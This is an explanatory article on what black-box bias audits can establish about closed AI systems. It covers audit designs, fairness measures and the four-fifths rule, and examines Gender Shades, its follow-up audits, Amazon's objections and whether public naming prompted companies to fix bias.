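# What black-box audits can and cannot establish about bias in closed AI systems

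## What is a black-box bias audit, and what does it measure?

A black-box bias audit tests whether an AI system produces different results for different groups of people, using only the inputs the auditor sends and the outputs the system returns. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Outsiders can audit most commercial AI systems only in this way, because the companies that build them let customers use the system, often through an API (an interface through which a program sends queries to a company's model and receives answers), but keep the code, the training data and the model itself private.

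A closed system can be treated as a function f. The auditor picks an input x, such as a résumé, and gets back an output f(x), such as a score from 0 to 100. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to how most people use Google Search or ChatGPT: they submit a query and get a response without learning how the system produced it. The inputs an auditor sends to measure the system form the audit set. Those inputs and their outputs are the only evidence, so the auditor can only infer how the system would score any other résumé.

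### What the auditor can see

Black-box access has two main alternatives. White-box access lets the auditor inspect or run the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). Outside-the-box access covers records about the system, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws these distinctions and uses "grey-box" for partial views, as when a company reveals the probabilities behind an answer. One kind of access does not always include another. For example, a lawyer who has a vendor's test reports but no login has outside-the-box access but cannot query the system.

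Researchers disagree about how useful queries alone are. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because the outputs indisputably come from the system and the same test still works after the company rebuilds the model. They concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic because there are too many possible inputs to cover, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

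### Where the word "audit" comes from

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to American civil rights activism. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination that no statute yet forbade, because information was their main means of persuasion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. These audits showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. Hiring researchers later moved from live testers to correspondence studies, field experiments in which researchers send matched fictitious applications to real employers and compare the responses.

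Computer scientists borrowed the word "audit" and broadened its meaning. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now use it for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including purely observational ones. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more narrowly, as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability.

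The word "independent" is ambiguous when applied to auditors, and researchers define the related labels differently. Cen and Alur call auditors internal if they work inside the organisation, external if the organisation hires them from outside, and third-party if they are outsiders it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract internal and reserve "external" for those without one. So the auditors that large online platforms must engage each year under the EU's Digital Services Act are external by Cen and Alur's definition and internal by Birhane and colleagues'. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor and who paid. A company's own staff can see a great deal, but outsiders tend not to trust their findings, partly because, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*, companies rarely share them.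 Auditors the company did not hire are free to publish but can often see very little of the system.

### Three designs and what each one needs

Auditors measure bias in three basic ways, and each depends on an ingredient that may be hard to get.

To audit a system with a labelled benchmark, the auditor runs inputs with known correct outputs through it and counts the mistakes for each group. Gender Shades, the 2018 study of commercial face analysis, used a gender label for every photograph to count how often the software was wrong. This method is much harder to apply to hiring, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the "right answer" for a résumé is usually somebody's opinion.

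A paired test doesn't require the auditor to know the right answers. The auditor sends two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs. This design works better for testing software than for studies that use human testers, because two files can be identical apart from that sign, while people always differ in ways that no researcher can fully match. The name must credibly convey the trait of interest and only that trait, which Vecchione and colleagues count among the main difficulties of correspondence studies. If a name suggests social class or age as well as race, the test measures the combined effect of those traits.

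An analysis of real outcomes examines decisions that the system has already made about real people. The auditor needs records of those decisions that include each person's group. Queries cannot supply these records, so this design requires more than black-box access. Usually an employer or vendor must cooperate, or someone with the power to compel them must step in.

### The measures, and a worked example

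Write d = 1 for a favourable decision, such as passing a résumé on to a recruiter, and y for the right answer, where there is one. For two groups A and B, where A is the more often selected:

- Selection rate of A = P(d = 1 | A), the share of the group that receives the favourable outcome.
- Demographic parity gap = P(d = 1 | A) − P(d = 1 | B), the difference between the two selection rates.
- Impact ratio of B = P(d = 1 | B) ÷ P(d = 1 | A), a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.
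- Error-rate gap = P(d ≠ y | A) − P(d ≠ y | B), the difference between the groups in how often the system is wrong.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Only the error-rate gap requires auditors to know the correct answers.

Suppose a résumé screener (software that scores, ranks or rejects applications before a person reads them) has processed applications from 200 invented applicants, and someone knows which applicants were qualified.

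| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and passed | 45 | 27 |
| Unqualified and passed | 5 | 7 |
| All passed | 50 | 34 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 34% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The demographic parity gap is 16 percentage points and the impact ratio is 34 ÷ 50 = 0.68, so the screener fails the four-fifths rule. But the error-rate gap is zero, because the screener passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. Two auditors could therefore calculate correctly and disagree, because one with a labelled benchmark would report no bias and one with only the selection rates would report a large one.

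Equal error rates can also mislead. A different screener might pass 40 people from each group, of whom all 40 are qualified in group A but only 30 are in group B. The two groups could then have the same selection rate and the same error rate of 10%, even though all the errors in group A are qualified people rejected and all those in group B are unqualified people passed. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the true positive rate, the share of qualified people who pass, which is 80% in group A and 100% in group B. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the difference between these rates, which it calls the "equal opportunity difference", alongside the impact ratio, and cites research on why such criteria conflict.

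Much also depends on which answers the audit counts as right. If "qualified" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers underrated group B, a zero error-rate gap shows only that the screener has reproduced their ratings faithfully.

The measures can give conflicting results for real systems too. COMPAS is a score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In figures from course slides at the University of Toronto, it rated 28% of African-American defendants high risk and 11% of white ones, which clearly fails demographic parity. Yet 70% of those rated high risk in each group did reoffend, so a high rating was equally predictive for both. The impact ratio depends on which outcome is counted. If the favourable outcome is avoiding a high-risk rating, the rates are 72% and 89% and the ratio is about 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold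 of 0.8. The ratio of the high-risk ratings themselves is about 2.5. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) warn in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that swapping "yes" for "no" in the formula produces a different measure. They also object to a version common in computer science that divides by the majority group's rate, which is the wrong denominator whenever a minority has the highest selection rate.

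### What the four-fifths rule is for

The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission publishes among its regulations (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity in selection rates large enough, practically and statistically, to prompt scrutiny. There are exceptions in both directions. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman passing would have closed the gap, and such a small sample is weak evidence. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,600 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.92, but chance would almost never produce such a difference, and the agencies may still find adverse impact if it matters in practice.

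According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination, because judges put more weight on tests of statistical significance. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency plans to rescind the guidelines. Final action on the interpretive parts was projected for November, and a separate proposal would drop the record-keeping duties. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Workers could still sue over disparate impact (a neutral practice that falls harder on one group) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which does not depend on the guidelines.

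### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who cite an audit may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a disparity exists on the audit set, that the group signal caused it, that it occurs in actual use, or that it is unlawful or unjustified.

Black-box access best supports the claim that a disparity exists on the audit set. The auditor needs the outputs, the group labels, the right answers if the measure uses them, and a check that chance does not explain the result. Cen and Alur treat this check as a hypothesis test and liken it to a legal presumption. The auditor starts by assuming there is no disparity and sets in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn that assumption. If both groups in the table above had the same chance of passing, a gap of 16 points or more would appear in only 2 or 3 of every 100 such samples.

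Only an experiment can show that the group signal caused the disparity. A benchmark alone cannot show this, because the inputs for the two groups differ in other ways. For example, the photographs of one group may be darker or blurrier. In the invented example, the different numbers of qualified applicants could produce the whole gap in selection rates, even if the screener never reacts to a sign of group membership. A paired test can isolate the signal, provided that the signal conveys nothing but group membership. It then shows only whether changing the name changes the score. A screener could ignore names completely and still reject most of group B because of something else in their résumés.

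To tell whether the disparity occurs in actual use, the auditor has to know whether the test inputs resemble real ones, whether the version and settings match those that customers run, and what people do with the output. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition product to compare photos of members of Congress with mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommends for public safety work, instead of the default 80%. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing systems as people really use them, which seems right, though the auditor then has to find out how people use them. They also cite research showing that judges follow risk scores inconsistently, so a disparity in the scores may grow or shrink before it affects a defendant.

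The last claim, that the disparity is unlawful or unjustified, is partly a legal and moral judgement. A disparity is not illegal in itself, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes, because an employer may be able to justify it. A worker who sues in the United States over disparate impact must first establish the right comparison. For women in the fire service in Brooklyn, for example, Watkins and colleagues ask whether a court should compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The worker must also show that a particular hiring practice caused the unequal result. This differs from the causal question in a paired test, because a practice can cause unequal results without reacting to any sign of group membership. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

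How much employers should have to prove for that defence is now disputed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must identify an alternative that works equally well and produces less disparity. An auditor who queries the employer's screener can't learn the employer's business reasons from it, or how well another tool would have worked.

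## What did Gender Shades test, and what did it establish?

Gender Shades used a labelled benchmark to test three commercial products that classified people in photographs as women or men. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published it in February 2018. The idea came from Buolamwini's experience with four demonstrations of face analysis software, which she recalls on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. When she ran her profile picture through them, two did not detect a face and the other two got her gender wrong. She wanted to know whether something about her own features caused this or whether a larger set of faces would produce the same errors.

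### Why the audit needed new photographs

An audit can measure an error-rate gap between groups only if its audit set contains enough people from each group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began by checking the makeup of two collections of faces that researchers already used to measure accuracy. IJB-A was a 2015 US government benchmark that its creators had meant to be geographically diverse, and Adience was a 2014 benchmark for gender classification. One author labelled the skin type in one photograph of each person. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the 500 people in IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 in Adience whose photographs were clear enough to label. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a product could have mislabelled all of them and still scored above 95%.

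How researchers collect photographs may explain part of this. Many use face-detection software to gather images, so people whose faces the software misses never enter the benchmark. IJB-A didn't rely on such software, but its subjects are public figures, who are disproportionately men.

Buolamwini and Gebru's replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains one official portrait of each of 1,270 members of parliament. They used politicians because they are public figures whose portraits are on government websites under permissive licences. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats: Rwanda (75 portraits), Senegal (149) and South Africa (437) for darker skin, and Sweden (349), Finland (197) and Iceland (63) for lighter skin. Of the people pictured, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

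Three annotators, including both authors, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type. They judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance. They classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. A board-certified dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels. Gender Shades then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker".

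### The test and its results

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. In *Gender Shades* (2017), the master's thesis that led to the paper, Buolamwini explains that she left the settings at their defaults, as a developer in a hurry might.

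| Share given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

These figures describe products from the spring of 2017, and IBM and Microsoft both announced improvements soon afterwards.

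Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of each service's errors. A company could still have presented the three services' overall accuracy of 93.7%, 90.0% and 87.9% as good enough for general use. Splitting the results by only one trait also understates the problem. Microsoft's service mislabelled 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

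The mix of people in a benchmark can further obscure differences in error rates between groups. If the error rates of IBM's service for the four groups had stayed the same on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix, its overall accuracy would have been about 95% instead of 87.9%, with no change to the product.

Gender Shades defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of people given a label who really belong under it. But the tables in Buolamwini's thesis show that the paper's figures are the share of each group that received the wrong label. The 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women also doesn't fit the paper's own totals, which imply a rate between 9% and 10%. The thesis, which used preliminary labels, gives 9.9%.

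Finally, the error rates seem to leave out faces that the software failed to detect. The thesis reports one error among 385 lighter-skinned men, although that group had 389 members. If undetected faces were left out, the problem Buolamwini first noticed, that software did not detect her face, would not have counted as an error.

### Could the photographs explain the gap?

Darker-skinned people make up 86.2% of the African parliamentarians in the benchmark and 3.1% of the European ones, so comparing results by skin type is nearly the same as comparing photos from African and European government websites. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, which could have made them easier to classify.

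To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone. Its portraits had a resolution comparable to the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of any country, and its parliament had both darker-skinned members (346) and lighter-skinned ones (91). The pattern was the same:

| South African portraits given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
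| Darker-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Only about 27 of these people were lighter-skinned women, so the zeros in that row are imprecise. Still, the check is good evidence for Buolamwini and Gebru's conclusion that differences between countries' photographs do not fully explain the gap.

Gender Shades also states that the quality of the camera's readings did not appear to confound the result. This is harder to establish because, as the paper notes, default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. That could happen even within a single parliament's photo sessions. The low error rates for darker-skinned men seem to count against poor exposure as the cause, but they don't rule it out. If the software tended to answer "male" whenever a face was hard to read, it would have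 labeled those men correctly by luck, and only the women's results would have suffered.

### Thresholds and training data

A gender classifier typically computes a score for each face and compares it with a threshold the company chose. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the final label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

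Without the underlying scores, Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell how the errors would change at another threshold. This matters most for Face++, which mislabelled 21.3% of women but only 0.7% of men. A different threshold might have mislabelled fewer women and more men, with an unknown effect on overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that companies that fix the threshold deprive customers of that choice.

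*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) provides some later evidence about IBM, using scores from its service in August 2018. Nearly all the darker-skinned women received an extreme score, in one direction or the other, so a modest change of threshold would have corrected few of the errors.

The companies also did not disclose their training data, so the audit could not test a common and plausible explanation for the results, that the products learned from too few darker-skinned women. In her thesis, Buolamwini also ran a fourth classifier, an openly available research model associated with the Adience dataset, and its results complicate that explanation. She estimated that Adience is 44.6% lighter-skinned women and 41.6% lighter-skinned men, yet the model mislabelled 31.3% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned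 men. She concluded that representation in the training data may not be the only factor.

### Skin tone, or something that goes with it?

Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin tone itself caused the errors. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or gender presentation that were rare in the training data. Their benchmark, like any made of real portraits, could not separate the effects of skin tone, face shape and gender presentation.

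Muthukumar and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, tried to isolate the effect of skin type with what amounts to a paired test. They assembled a close copy of the benchmark with 1,204 portraits, changed the brightness of the skin in each portrait, and sent both versions to IBM's gender classification service. With the simpler of two recolouring methods, the score moved by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the darker-skinned women. With the more realistic method, that share was 76.6%. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

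That conclusion is a little too strong. Under the realistic method, nine of the 212 darker-skinned women received the right label only after the researchers lightened their skin in the images. Nine is a small share of 212 but about a quarter of the women the service had originally mislabelled. The experiment still shows that skin tone cannot explain most of the errors in that version of IBM's product. It does not show what caused the errors in the Microsoft and Face++ products, which returned no scores to compare.

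The IBM team next tested whether hair explained the errors. Of 33 mislabelled darker-skinned women they examined, 29 had short hair. The service correctly classified 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. The team then cropped the hair out of the pictures. The commercial service could not process such tightly cropped faces, so they trained their own classifier on facial features that IBM's software extracted. It was still less accurate for darker-skinned women (66.3%) than for lighter-skinned women (80.6%). The team therefore rejected hair as the main cause and pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. But because their classifier had no information about hair, its results cannot show how much the commercial service relied on hair.

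Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), from Amazon Web Services and two universities, reached a different answer in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They objected that Gender Shades was observational, not experimental. They used an image generator to create grids of artificial faces that differed in chosen traits, such as skin tone and hair length, and asked people to judge what each face looked like. They then tested two classifiers they had trained. On a replica of the parliamentary benchmark, these models made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as in Gender Shades. On the artificial faces, the errors varied with gender, hair length, age and facial hair instead of skin colour.

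The two teams disagree even about how many of the lighter-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none do, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%. Presumably they defined short hair differently. Both teams worked for companies that sold face analysis, and neither experimented on the 2017 products.

The cause is therefore unsettled, though both teams' evidence points away from skin tone alone. The cause matters to engineers because adding darker faces to the training data may not help much if the model is reacting to short hair. It matters less to a woman whom the software mislabels, and it does not change the original finding that the products made far more errors on darker-skinned women in this benchmark.

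### Guessing gender is different from recognising a person

Gender Shades tested only classification, in which software assigns a face to a category such as female or male. It did not test detection, which finds out whether a picture contains a face. It also did not test verification, which compares two pictures to see whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone, or identification, which searches a gallery for a match, as police do with a suspect's photograph. The benchmark could not have tested verification or identification because it has just one picture of each person.

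Press coverage often missed that Gender Shades tested only gender classification. The New York Times ran the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* also encouraged readers to generalize, saying that similar bias "probably" affected other tasks. The introduction to Gender Shades discusses police use of face recognition at length, although the conclusion leaves identification and verification to future work. After a follow-up audit in 2019, the technology policy think tank ITIF objected in *Note to Press* (2019) that the evidence did not support the headlines.

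In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) tested whether photographs that gender classifiers mislabel are also more likely to cause face recognition errors. They ran about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs through three gender classifiers and two face recognition systems. Mislabelled photographs were slightly less likely than others to produce a false match, the error that could lead police to the wrong person. They were more likely to produce a false non-match, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. An audit of gender labels is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a wrongful arrest. Other research does find that face recognition is less accurate for women and for Black people, but that conclusion has to rest on tests of face recognition itself.

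The same experiment also supports Gender Shades. All three classifiers, including products from Microsoft and Amazon, were least accurate on African-American women, so the ordering of the groups does not depend on parliamentary portraits or on comparing Africans with Scandinavians.

Gender Shades also did not examine how the labels were used. In her thesis, Buolamwini applied the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' hiring or promotion rates, to accuracy. IBM's service was 65.3% accurate on darker-skinned women and 99.7% accurate on lighter-skinned men, a ratio of 0.65, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8. But a correct gender label is not a benefit like a job or a promotion. To show harm, someone would have to find out what a customer did with the labels and what happened to the people who were mislabeled.

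### Disputes over the labels and portraits

Gender Shades labelled everyone female or male, which leaves out people who are neither and may misdescribe transgender people. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender reductionist, but said they used it because all the products they tested offered only those two labels. The companies did not explain whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. The "right answers" in the benchmark are therefore judgements about whether other people would perceive a politician as a woman or a man. These judgements are probably accurate for most members of parliament, but the politicians did not supply the labels themselves.

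The Fitzpatrick scale is crude for this purpose. It has three categories for people whom others perceive as White and only three for everyone else, and the annotators judged skin from photographs instead of measuring it. Gender Shades therefore used just two broad groups, so that confusing type V with type VI, for instance, would make no difference. Confusing type III with type IV still would, but few people were near that boundary. In the thesis's preliminary labels, 163 people were type III and 54 were type IV. The drawback is that the benchmark contains few people with mid-toned skin, and it includes no parliament from Asia or the Americas.

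Gender Shades grouped faces by skin type, though some readers would have preferred race. Buolamwini explains on the MIT page that racial categories are historical and social and change over time, whereas image-analysis software responds to what is visible. She also warns that skin type is a limited proxy for ethnicity. The figures for "darker-skinned women" should therefore not be quoted as error rates for Black women, a group Buolamwini and Gebru did not measure.

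Gender Shades used portraits of politicians, who usually pose facing the camera in steady light with a neutral expression or a smile. Customers' own photographs are likely to be less controlled. Buolamwini and Gebru chose easy pictures on purpose and argued that error rates would be higher on difficult ones. That is reasonable, but it is less clear that the gap between groups would also grow, since bad lighting and odd angles might raise everyone's error rate.

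More fundamentally, equal accuracy may be the wrong goal. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), which Buolamwini co-wrote, argues that gender classification can do harm even when the label is correct, for example by reinforcing stereotypes. An audit that pushes companies to perfect the task may help normalize it. The paper also responds to legislative proposals that would have made results from audits such as Gender Shades a condition for accrediting face-processing products. It opposes treating the audits as certificates of safety, partly because a company can improve on the task and groups that an audit covers and neglect the rest.

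## Did the companies fix what the face audits found?

By August 2018, all three companies audited in Gender Shades had released new gender classifiers that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. It is less clear whether the audit caused the improvement, or whether the companies also improved on tasks nobody had audited.

### Warning the companies and repeating the test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, before the results became public on 9 February 2018. Computer security researchers similarly report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it, then publish whether or not the fix is ready. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

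Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three services again on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades. As before, they counted the more likely label as the service's answer and left out faces the software failed to detect.

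| | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, August 2018 | Gap between worst- and best-served groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

Microsoft and Face++ eliminated about nine-tenths of their errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM about half. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by doing worse on other groups. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates at all five companies. Buolamwini told Congress that even a gap of a few points affects many people when a product processes millions of faces (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019).

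The re-test also helps show whether poor exposure of darker skin had made some portraits too hard to classify, which Gender Shades left open. Microsoft's new version classified almost all of the same portraits correctly, so they must have contained enough information.

A company could have tuned its product to this benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their files with any company, but the paper gave enough detail to rebuild the benchmark, and IBM did. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, described the new model as more balanced "across the benchmark that Joy was looking at", according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*. Someone had to test other faces to find out whether the improvement carried over to other people.

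### Amazon's objections

Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, had an error rate on darker-skinned women close to those of IBM and Face++ before their updates. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the research misleading in the division's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood complained that Raji and Buolamwini had not stated what confidence threshold they used. ITIF made a similar objection and quoted Amazon's documentation, which recommends a threshold of at least 99% when a wrong label could harm someone. The threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% on the original.

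But a high threshold also removes correct answers. Suppose a service mislabels 20 of 100 women, and the threshold removes 15 of those wrong answers and 25 right ones. The error rate drops from 20% to 8%, because only 5 of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, but 40 women get no usable answer. If the service still answers for nearly all the men, part of the gap between men and women is now in missing answers instead of errors. An auditor should therefore report both the error rate and the share of missing answers at several thresholds. Rekognition returns a confidence score with each label, so outside auditors could settle this part of the dispute by querying it.

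The audits could not establish which confidence threshold customers use. Buolamwini replied to Amazon that people often keep the default settings. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition to search for suspects. It told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. *About-Face*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that Amazon had worked with the county on a system that listed the most likely matches no matter how low their scores were.

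A 99% threshold for face recognition does not mean that 99% of matches are right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that similarity scores are not probabilities and that their meaning varies between developers and often between versions of the same software. Someone has to test the software to find out how many errors it makes for each group at a given threshold.

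Amazon announced major improvements to its software in November 2018, after the August test but before the results came out in January 2019, so Wood called the tested version outdated. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using older versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. Only Amazon could answer that, but outsiders could query the new version to see whether it was better.

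Amazon said it had run its own test on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and had found no significant difference in accuracy. It published neither the images nor the error rates. Buolamwini objected that nobody could assess the result without knowing more about the dataset. Wood also wrote that Amazon could not reproduce the published findings, but that failure is hard to interpret without knowing which version and threshold Amazon tried.

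Like Gender Shades, the new audit covered only gender labels, which are a form of face analysis. Wood stressed that face recognition is a separate Rekognition feature, built with different technology and data. Buolamwini replied that any software that processes faces needs testing for bias, and that police could use gender labels to narrow a search. ITIF countered that police do not use such software to determine anyone's gender. Querying Rekognition cannot show how police use it.

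An auditor could test the matching feature directly by submitting photographs of people whose identities the auditor knows. Amazon reported one such test, which compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Wood did not say how many true matches the software missed at that threshold, or break the results down by group. A strict threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so the reported result covers only one of the two kinds of error.

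### The celebrity test

In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai for *Saving Face*, using new faces and more tasks. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in Gender Shades. They used 20 photographs of each person, half of them smiling, and counted an age estimate as correct if it was within eight years.

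| Gap in accuracy between best- and worst-served groups, in points | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Face detection | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were almost perfect on gender. Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points amounts to one photograph, and Amazon's gap amounts to two. Amazon's claim that its new version was much better therefore looks right, at least for clear pictures of famous people. This does not undermine the August 2018 result, which concerned a different version.

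Both companies' systems predicted age least accurately for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that have been publicly tested.

The age result is weaker evidence than it looks from the number of photographs, because each group contained only 20 people. If the software misjudged one woman's age in all her pictures, her group's accuracy would fall by five percentage points. The correct ages are also uncertain, because the team subtracted each celebrity's date of birth from the date the photograph was uploaded, which would give too high an age for an old picture.

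Clarifai had a smaller age gap, but it was right only 55% of the time overall. The direction of the gaps also varied. Amazon's smile detector, for example, was most accurate on darker-skinned women and least accurate on lighter-skinned men.

### Did public naming cause the repairs?

The gender results are consistent with public naming getting companies to fix bias, and the age results with companies fixing only the biases auditors test for. Both explanations could be true, but neither audit was designed to show what caused the changes.

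A before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the audit with everything else that changed in the meantime. Face software was improving anyway, and a company may have been about to release a better version. IBM's update came so quickly that some of the work may have begun before the warning, though outsiders cannot tell. To separate the audit's effect from the general trend, researchers need a control group, meaning similar companies that the audit did not name:

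effect of the audit ≈ change at the named companies − change at the unnamed companies

Amazon and Kairos cannot serve as that control group because nobody had tested them on the benchmark in 2017. If Amazon had mislabelled 50% of darker-skinned women then, its error rate would have fallen by 19 points without the company being named, about as much as Microsoft's, and the audit would appear to have had little effect. If Amazon's rate had been 31% all along, the audit might explain all of Microsoft's improvement. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast the two unnamed companies had improved, but they still conclude that the audit motivated the named companies to act, which the comparison cannot show.

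Even with earlier figures, the unnamed companies would have been an imperfect control group, because they had also heard about Gender Shades. If the publicity led them to improve too, subtracting their progress would understate the audit's effect.

The companies' own statements are better evidence of a causal link. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes an IBM representative describing "a very fruitful relationship" since then. The audit probably influenced both companies, though nobody can say by how much. Its influence on Face++ is harder to establish. Raji and Buolamwini found little public response from the company, at least in English, yet its error rate on darker-skinned women fell by more percentage points than any other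 company's.

Amazon's timing also complicates the case for public naming, because its big update came two months before *Actionable Auditing* appeared. If that update closed the gender gap, the bad publicity in January 2019 cannot have been the reason, although Amazon may have been reacting to Gender Shades. Clarifai is also an imperfect comparison, because it was much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon and may have had a less accurate classifier for reasons unrelated to audits.

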